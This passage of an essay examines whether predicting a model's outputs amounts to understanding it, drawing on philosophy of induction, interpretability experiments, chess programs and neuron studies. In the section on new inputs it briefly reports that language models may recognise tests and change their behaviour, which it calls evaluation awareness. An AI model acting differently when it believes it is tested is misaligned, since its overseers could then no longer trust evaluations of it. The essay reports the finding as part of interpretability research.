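plus a fifth term that she always leaves out, and she sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose the fifth weight is 0.1 and the factors are 10, 10, 20, 10 and 10. The true value is 34. Bob predicts 20, while Alice predicts 33, even if she swaps the first two weights. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better, although Bob has a better understanding of his model.

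The example is convincing only if one already accepts that better predictions indicate better understanding, which is the point in dispute. If Alice's extra factors were like the branch code, she would predict better than Bob without knowing more about what drives the system. Crook and Kästner make a stronger argument when they describe how scientists use such models. They hold that understanding also includes answering questions about a system and knowing how to intervene in it, and that it draws on many models and experiments. They cite a study of working memory in which researchers trained networks with and without a mechanism for short-term changes in the connections between neurons. The networks with the mechanism coped better with the loss of connections and behaved more like the prefrontal cortex of primates. Researchers learned something about the brain from this comparison without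 following either kind of network in detail.

Their distinction has a different effect when people want to understand an AI model. The bank's network then takes the place of the brain, and the surrogate takes the place of Bob's formula. A loan officer may memorize the surrogate and predict its outputs perfectly, even though the network refuses applicants the surrogate would approve. Researchers who test her should therefore score her predictions against the network's decisions, not the surrogate's, and include applicants on whom the network and surrogate disagree.

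## Which new inputs must the predictions cover?

To test a loan officer on the applicants whom a surrogate gets wrong, researchers first have to find those applicants. The definition of simulatability doesn't help, because it requires correct predictions on new inputs without specifying which kind. A new input may come from the next customer at the same branch, a customer of a branch that opens next year, or someone who fills in the form in a way nobody has before. A person may predict the model's outputs perfectly in the first case and badly in the other two.

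### Rules that agree so far

Any finite list of outputs fits many rules. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983) shows this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald dug up after the date will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

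We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue before it and bleen afterward. Goodman thought it pointless to say that good predictions follow past regularities without saying which ones, since "regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere". His own answer was entrenchment, meaning that we prefer "green" because people have used it in so many predictions before.

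The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's 1982 example, in which someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic replies that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else, so the answer should be 5. The person's past sums are all consistent with this. Kripke asked what makes it true that someone meant plus, which is a harder question than what to expect next. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes James Shaw's reply that the person meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the sums people have actually done.

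Entrenchment and regularity may explain why people choose the rules they do, but they are poor guides to how a neural network will respond to new inputs. The network's weights determine its output for every possible input, and those outputs don't have to continue the earlier pattern in a way people find natural. For example, one image model identifies fish by the fingers of the fishermen, which few people would have guessed.

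Suppose the outsider has inferred the bank's three rules, and they fit every decision she has seen. A rival account adds a rule at the top, "refuse anyone whose salary is in a foreign currency". If none of the applicants in her test had such a salary, both accounts imply the same decisions, so her results don't favor either. If one applicant in 2,000 has a foreign-currency salary, a random test of 300 applicants will include none of them about 86% of the time.

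The outsider is better off than Goodman's gem expert, who has to wait for the date to pass. If the bank lets her try out applications, she can enter a foreign salary today and see what happens, though she has to think of trying it first.

### Three hundred correct predictions

A random test does limit how often the outsider can be wrong. Let p be the share of applicants whose decisions she would mispredict. The chance that she gets n randomly drawn applicants right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is just under 5%, so a perfect score would be surprising if she were wrong any more often than that. For other values of n, one can solve

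(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for her error rate. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Medical researchers use the same formula when nobody in a drug trial has had a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, but warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug is harmless. It also matters how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

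The rule gives modest guarantees. Twenty correct predictions in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 14% (calculated with the exact equation, which is needed for a number this small). After 300, the limit is 1%, which would still allow 1,000 wrong predictions a year at a bank with 100,000 annual applications. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million correct predictions with no mistakes, which at ten seconds each is almost a year of continuous work.

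The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs from another source. Imagine the bank opens a branch in a border town where half of the customers earn their salaries abroad. If the rival account is the true one, the outsider will now be wrong about every such customer whom the three rules would approve. Her 300 correct predictions were not luck, and the 1% limit was right for the old branches. The word "examined" in Goodman's definition can even apply literally to language models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models can often tell a test from real use. They may change their behavior when they recognize a test, a problem that the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls evaluation awareness.

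This is awkward for the sufficiency claim. If "new inputs" means more inputs from the same source, the outsider passes the test without knowing about a rule that affects half the people in the border town. If it means every possible input, she fails, but so will almost everyone who works from a few short rules, and no test of practical length could show that someone had passed. The evidence claim is easier to adapt. Correct predictions are evidence that a person understands how the model treats inputs like those in the test, and the evidence is weaker for inputs that are less like them.

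### What happens in the other ten percent?

An early attempt to make neural networks simulatable shows how much can depend on the inputs that a simple account leaves out. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, adopted Lipton's strict definition and trained networks so that a small decision tree could imitate them. Training normally minimizes a network's errors. They added a penalty and minimized

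λ Ω(W) + total error

where W stands for the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find Ω(W), one fits a decision tree to the network's own outputs and counts how many yes-or-no questions the tree needs for an average input. A network that only a complicated tree can imitate therefore pays a higher penalty. Training requires a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, which this one doesn't, so Wu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to estimate it.

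Wu and colleagues tried the method on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and on speech recordings. The trees were small enough to work through by hand. They agreed with the networks on about 85 to 90% of test examples overall. Agreement was lowest, at 81%, for whether a sepsis patient would die in the hospital, and highest, at 93%, for several other outcomes. Wu and colleagues concluded that the trees would be trustworthy in most cases.

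A doctor with a particular patient will want to know what the network does in the remaining cases, which the tree can't show. Those cases matter more than their number suggests. Where the tree and the network agree, they are right or wrong together, so any advantage in accuracy that the network has must come from the patients on whom they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10 patients in 100, and the network is right about seven of these and the tree about three. The network is then four percentage points more accurate, which is the reason to use it instead of the tree, but the tree is wrong about what the network does for all ten of those patients.

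Percentage agreement can also make the tree look better than it is. If a network predicts survival for 90 patients in 100, a "tree" that has no questions and always predicts survival will agree with it 90% of the time. The penalty has a similar weakness because it is also an average. Wu and colleagues considered counting every question in the tree, but thought this might penalize accurate trees that are short for most patients and need more complicated logic for a few outliers. Their choice was sensible, since they cared about the work needed for a typical prediction, but it means that a network can treat unusual patients in complicated ways with little increase in the penalty.

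A sepsis specialist still found the trees useful because they helped him see what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He thought it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in the hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But the tree and the network agreed least on this outcome, so an odd branch might come from the tree rather than the network. Checking this would require running the network on such patients.

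The method may be useful even if it doesn't account for every decision, because a network that a small tree can nearly imitate may be easier to inspect in other ways, even where the tree fails. But this doesn't help investigators after an accident if the patient was one of the exceptions. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019), deals with cases where one tree imitates the network poorly by using a separate tree for each of several regions of the data. At the bank, this might mean one tree for existing customers and another for new ones. However, someone has to define the regions in advance, and an exception that cuts across them can still go unnoticed.

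### When the inputs get harder

When agreement is 85 or 90%, users can at least tell that something is missing. Researchers often simplify a network's internal numbers before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the numbers vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of simplified networks with those of the originals and found that the two could agree almost perfectly until the inputs changed.

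The first task used strings of brackets such as ([]{}), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The researchers trained small transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether they could predict the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten places back. The original models were always right on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

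Friedman and colleagues then simplified the transformer's attention, the part that determines which earlier symbols influence the next prediction. When they reduced the relevant numbers to four for each symbol, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often went wrong where the original was right. Anyone who had studied the simplified network would have expected the original to fail in those cases too.

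Another simplification made the network attend only to the symbol with the highest score. This version still matched the original on new patterns, where the other one had failed. It also diverged with deeper nesting, but in the opposite direction. It was right slightly more often than the original, so it would have made people overconfident about the original. A simplification can therefore match the original after one change in the inputs and diverge after another, and the direction of the error isn't predictable either.

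Their analysis suggests that the reduced numbers kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lost finer detail. An odd depth must be one if brackets go only two deep, but it could be any of six values if they go twelve deep. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a cleaner demonstration with a network that had learned both an easy feature of its inputs and a hard one. A simplified version that kept only the two main directions identified the easy feature perfectly, but versions with fewer than four directions did no better than chance on the hard one. A test that covered only the easy feature would make the two-direction version look like a complete account of the network.

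The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified networks were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but just as faithful on Java with deeper nesting. The gap between languages was small for spaces and reserved words, which depend mostly on nearby text, and largest when the network had to copy a name from earlier in the program. In one case, simplifying a single component reduced agreement with the original network on such names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar language.

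They compare this with research on the retina. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so scientists who showed the eye only simple bars and grids could not have discovered what those cells do.

These networks were small, and the simplified versions were programs rather than rules that people applied from memory. The experiments show how a good account of familiar inputs can fail on others, but not how often this happens with current language models. Simplifying several components at once, as interpretations of whole mechanisms often require, might make the gaps larger, but Friedman and colleagues left that to later work.

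### Rare errors with large costs

Most scores in simulatability studies are averages over the test inputs, so they treat all wrong predictions alike. Suppose a hospital has two explanations of a model that recommends doses. Nurses who read the first mispredict 2% of the recommendations, but only by trivial amounts. Nurses who read the second mispredict only 0.1%, but in those cases they expect a safe dose when the model recommends a fatal one for someone with kidney failure. The second explanation still has the higher average accuracy, 99.9% compared with 98%.

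To compare them by expected harm, one multiplies the probability of each input by the cost of mispredicting it:

expected harm = Σ P(x) × d(x) × c(x)

Here d(x) is 1 if the prediction for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and c(x) is the harm a wrong prediction would cause. If a trivial error has a harm of 1 and a fatal one 10,000, the first explanation has an expected harm of 0.02 and the second 10, or 500 times as much. No simulatability score can reflect this difference unless someone specifies how harmful each error is.

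*Big bang, low bar* states the general rule that one should watch for ways things could go badly wrong, even when they seem unlikely. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because cold weather affected components called O-rings. Successful launches in warmer weather are weak evidence about a launch in the cold, for the same reason that the bank's old branches are weak evidence about the border town.

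A stricter score than average accuracy would divide the inputs into groups and report the accuracy in the worst one. The groups are necessary because a score based on the worst single input would fall to zero after one wrong prediction. With groups, a hospital could see that its nurses predict the model well in general but badly for patients with kidney failure. However, each group needs its own sample. Showing that the error rate in a group is probably below 1% takes about 300 predictions in that group, all of them correct. If only one applicant in 2,000 has a foreign salary, a random sample would need about 600,000 applications to include 300 such applicants.

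### Aiming the test

A defender of prediction tests can reply that testers may choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random. If they suspect that foreign salaries matter, they can write 300 applications with foreign salaries and test the outsider on those. Several of the better experiments already target difficult cases. Hase and Bansal focused on their model's errors, and Kenny and colleagues on a car's surprising moves. Choosing inputs this way changes what the score means, just as the effect of self-explanations depended on how researchers altered the questions. A careful study would therefore report results for both random and chosen inputs.

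When the inputs have a simple structure, a test can cover many unusual cases without anyone having to suspect a particular one. If the bank's form has 20 yes-or-no questions, there are over a million ways to fill it in. But each combination of answers to any three questions appears in about one random form in eight, so 2,400 randomly completed forms will contain about 300 examples of every such combination. At ten seconds each, the outsider could predict the outputs for all of them in under seven hours. A hidden rule that depends on three answers or fewer would have little chance of going undetected. Some of the forms would describe people who couldn't exist, such as a homeowner who has never had an address, and errors on those may not matter.

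This works only because someone has already listed the questions. If the form doesn't ask about currency and the network gets it from a scanned payslip, randomizing the answers won't vary the currency, however many forms are tested. Photographs and ordinary text come with no list of what might matter. To catch the model that recognized fish by fingers, a tester would have had to think of showing it a fish alone or a fisherman alone.

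Computers can do some of the searching. If the outsider writes her rules as a program, another program can generate millions of applications and report those on which her rules and the network disagree. It will still find only the kinds of exception it can generate. Researchers who can look inside the network may get better ideas about where to search, for example if they find a pattern of activity that appears only with foreign salaries. But they usually work from simplified pictures of the network, which tend to show the strongest patterns. In the experiments with brackets and code, those patterns were not always enough to predict what a network would do with unfamiliar inputs.

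## Can you understand a model without predicting it?

Researchers who have looked inside a network may still be unable to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar input. According to the necessity claim, they therefore don't understand the network, because anyone who understands a model can predict its outputs. The claim is hard to defend for models that outperform people at their tasks.

Suppose a chess player can work out, within the time limits of a game, which move a program will choose in any position. She can then play as well as the program by making those moves herself. If the program is stronger than every human, no such player can exist. So if a model is interpretable only when people can predict all its outputs, an interpretable model can't be better at its task than people are. Lipton's strict definition has this consequence because it requires a person to step through the calculation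 in reasonable time, and so does the predictive definition if it covers every output. The problem also arises outside games, since models now find proofs that no person had found, such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The argument works only if prediction is nearly perfect, though. Someone who predicts 95% of the program's moves will get every move of a 40-move game right only about 13% of the time, because 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13. In the other games she would play at least one different move, and one bad move can be enough to lose. She could score 95% on a simulatability test and still be a much weaker player than the program.

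People can also catch up with a model by learning from it. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Someone who usually loses can learn a program made of these rules, predict its moves, and never lose again. The argument therefore shows only that a simulatable model can't be better than the people who have learned it. In principle, training could discover a rule for chess that plays better than any human does now and is simple enough for anyone to learn and use, but nobody has found one.

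### Knowing who will win

You can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considers a match between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a loss would count against that belief.

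His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives well enough and knows the city. He doesn't even need to know where the journey starts, whereas astronomers normally predict the planets' movements by calculating forward from their present positions.

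A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. We can predict that the ball will reach the bottom without predicting its bounces, and we can prove it from the probability of each bounce alone. The commenter argues that the probability of each move isn't enough to predict that Kasparov will win, and that we also have to know he is trying to win. This seems wrong if we have the probabilities for every possible position, since we could then calculate how often he wins. But nobody has all of those probabilities, and we don't need them if we know his aim and his strength.

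These examples are weak evidence against the necessity claim because the spectator hardly understands Kasparov's chess. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*), are a better counterexample. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that the builders could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it produced while running. But they couldn't have predicted all its moves during a game, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Unless they didn't understand their own program, understanding a model doesn't require being able to predict each of its outputs.

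The essay adds, however, that they could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behavior. For example, raising a number that set the value of a bishop should make the program less likely to give up its bishops.

### Running a program on blank paper

With unlimited time, Deep Blue's builders could have worked out its moves by hand, just as a person could calculate a network's output from its weights. If a program examines 100 million positions before each move, a person checking one position a second would need more than three years per move.

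In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a definition of interpretability that allows for understanding a model without predicting it. He distinguished "decision simulatability", the ability to step through what an algorithm does and arrive at the same output, from "theory simulatability", which requires knowing the procedure itself. In his test for theory simulatability, a person studies an algorithm for a few hours, gives up all access to it, and then has to run it with a pen and blank paper. Monte Carlo tree search passes this test. It chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and concentrating on the ones that have gone well so far. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorize its weights.

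Lipton limits the time for carrying out the calculation, while Barnett limits the time for learning it. A superhuman program can therefore pass Barnett's test even if a person who has learned it would need years to find each move and so couldn't use it to win a timed game.

Critics replied that a person with enough paper and time can run any program, so the important part of the test is the few hours of study. Tree search passes because people can quickly reduce it to something they can remember, which suggests that the real subject is compression. The usual measure of how far one can compress some data is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. But this measure ignores how hard it is to find that program. A network might have a short description that nobody will ever discover. One critic therefore suggested a measure that also counts running time:

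Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. A systematic search through all programs would find the best one after roughly 2ᴷᵗ steps. If the best program is 100 bits long and runs for about a million (2²⁰) steps, then Kt is 120 and the search is infeasible. People don't search blindly, so this is only a rough model of what someone can learn in an afternoon. But it explains why a short description doesn't help if nobody can find it.

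A decision tree with a thousand questions fails the simulatability test because nobody can remember them all in order, even though each question is easy to read. Barnett accepted this and said he didn't mean the definition to be precise. Another objection was that someone could learn how to train the network and then retrain it by hand, though she would have to remember all the training data and the random numbers training started from. Barnett answered that this would make only the training procedure transparent, and that we care about the model.

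### Knowing the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording take the training procedure more seriously. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, which people understand and can teach to students. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although researchers can inspect every one, they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, meaningful understanding has required a compact description. The code that trains a neural network is compact, but the trained network may not have any compact description. In Go, for example, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each. A player who has learned a few rules for playing well could still improve a lot by learning the rest, and centuries of instruction books haven't changed this.

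Recognizing objects is also hard to compress because the world is full of particulars. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No short principle implies these facts, so a network must store them to match a person's knowledge of balloons.

Someone who knows the recipe can change the code to build a network for another task, or guess that a network will do badly with objects missing from its training data. But she can't tell from the recipe what a particular network learned. At the bank, the same training could produce a network that relies on missed payments or one that relies on the branch code, because the two often go together. In the pneumonia case, the way hospitals treated asthma explains why the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, but researchers first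 had to look at the model to discover that it did.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, go further and reject the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and know what they are for and what mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They also deny that understanding a system requires being able to predict it, because all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people can't predict, and experts understand them anyway. They suspect that calling neural networks mysterious mainly helps to sell AI.

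Unpredictability alone doesn't make a system mysterious. A pendulum hanging from another pendulum obeys simple equations, but its motion soon becomes unpredictable because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Physicists still consider it understood.

In terms of Marr's three levels, the designers of a network know what it is supposed to compute and how its arithmetic works, but not the algorithm in between. Knowing that a chess program's purpose is to win, or having the computer in front of you, won't help you much when you play against it. But if you know that it looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four moves to carry out and expect the program to miss it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* makes a similar point about a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who asks how it works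 wants to hear about gears, and an accurate account of quantum fields would not answer the question.

Guest and colleagues therefore disagree with their critics partly about what "understanding" means. Knowing a system's purpose and arithmetic is one kind of understanding, and it doesn't depend on predicting outputs, but a rejected loan applicant or an opponent of the chess program needs a different kind.

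### Knowing the parts

Some recent work suggests that people can learn much more about the middle level by studying single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons have jobs people can understand. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was one of the OpenAI researchers who had GPT-4 describe neurons in 2023. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

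Cammarata thinks many neurons only seemed to do unrelated jobs. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated things together. He now thinks it responded to a V shape they have in common. Other neurons expand what they detect in small steps during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

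Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such descriptions by prediction. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. They also tested whether the descriptions captured a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. They switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values estimated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. That is an improvement on the descriptions from 2023, which did badly when researchers tested whether the neurons affected the model as described.

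You can know what each part of a model does without knowing how the parts work together. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports the idea that neurons are legible. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or piece of a word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

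This may explain why experts give such different figures. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an *MIT Technology Review* article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can know the main job of most neurons and very little about how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

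Partial knowledge of this kind can still explain a particular output. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes a demonstration in which a small language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce found strong activations that usually went with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. They understood this mistake well enough to correct it, though they could not have predicted most of the model's outputs on other subjects.

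### When there is no shortcut

Even complete knowledge of the parts may not be enough to predict the whole. A reader commenting on *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about the circuits inside neural networks, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other square turns off or stays off.

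Anyone who knows the rules can predict a square's next state. But its state after t steps can depend on every square up to t places away in any direction, or (2t + 1)² squares in all. For a million steps, that is about four trillion. If those squares start in a random pattern, there is no obvious way to find the square's state at that point except to run the game. So a person can understand how every change comes about and still be unable to predict whether the square will be on after a million steps.

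A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without going through the steps in between. A coin that turns over every minute is reducible. If it shows heads now, we can tell that it will show heads in 100 minutes without working through each turn. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be, because they are complex and interact with complex surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to find out what such a system will do in some environment is to run it there, however much researchers know about its internals.

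The essay quotes ecologists who observe that people can often explain what an ecosystem did afterward, even though they could not have predicted it. If the explanations are correct, this would be understanding without prediction. But hindsight makes false stories convincing, which is why Douglas wanted explanations to lead to new predictions.

The essay relies on comparisons with living systems and doesn't prove that neural networks are irreducible. There is also reason to expect some shortcuts, because networks learn from a world in which trees, cars and sentences recur in similar forms, and a network that does well has probably picked up some of that regularity. An encryption program, by contrast, may contain no pattern that people could use, because its designers tried to eliminate such patterns.

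The overall behavior of an irreducible system can also be predictable. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but the gas law relates its pressure to its temperature. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but can roughly predict the forest's mix of species. The essay accepts such predictions but warns that they are limited in scope. One reader, Erik, replied that a limited prediction may be all we need. If researchers could see that a network searches through possible moves and assigns high values to winning positions, they could guess, without ever running it, that it plays chess well. Similarly, they might learn whether an AI system would become dangerous outside the laboratory without predicting everything it would do there.

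### What the grandmasters learned

Defenders of the necessity claim can use this reply to defend a weaker version, that someone who understands a model must be able to predict some features of its behavior but need not predict each output exactly. Deep Blue's builders meet this condition, and so does anyone who knows that a chess program looks only three moves ahead. The weaker claim also fits de Regt and Dieks's idea that someone who finds a theory intelligible can see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly.

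The condition could become too easy to meet. Everyone can predict that a chess program will make a legal move, so that prediction provides no information. If a position has 32 legal moves, correctly naming the program's move provides log₂ 32, or 5 bits, and correctly narrowing the choice to eight moves provides log₂ (32/8), or 2 bits. Even an informative prediction may not come from understanding, since anyone who has heard of a program's reputation can predict that it will win. The weaker claim therefore needs a baseline, as the prediction tests do. A person who understands a model should be able to predict things about it that an equally skilled person who hadn't studied it could not.

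Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, came close to testing this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. They searched its activations for patterns, which they called concepts, that lead to particular plans. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something missing from human games. Then they chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

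Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions illustrating three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's moves and predicted continuations. Finally, they chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The percentages in the table are from the study, and the numbers in brackets are those that fit its design.

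| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, they went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one of them by only one move. The study had no comparison group that skipped the middle phase, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the positions may have varied in difficulty, so easier positions could explain some of the gain.

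One grandmaster's comments illustrate this learning. In one position, the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it farther, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which in one variation allowed White to sacrifice the queen. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what it provoked. On new positions for the same concept, this player found two of AlphaZero's four moves, having found none before. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an earlier position rejected its move in a later one, apparently because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

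The results fit the weaker claim better than the original one. The grandmasters seem to have grasped some of AlphaZero's plans, though they missed more than half of its moves. The score may underestimate what they learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as an error.

But the score may also reflect chess skill rather than an understanding of AlphaZero. The grandmasters were looking for good moves, and AlphaZero usually plays good moves, so anyone who gets better at chess will agree with it more often. Another item from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), based on a November article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that it is hard to judge how complete the players' understanding was, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A more direct test would be to ask grandmasters to identify the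 goal of AlphaZero's play in a new position, and compare their answers with those of equally strong players who had practiced on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves.
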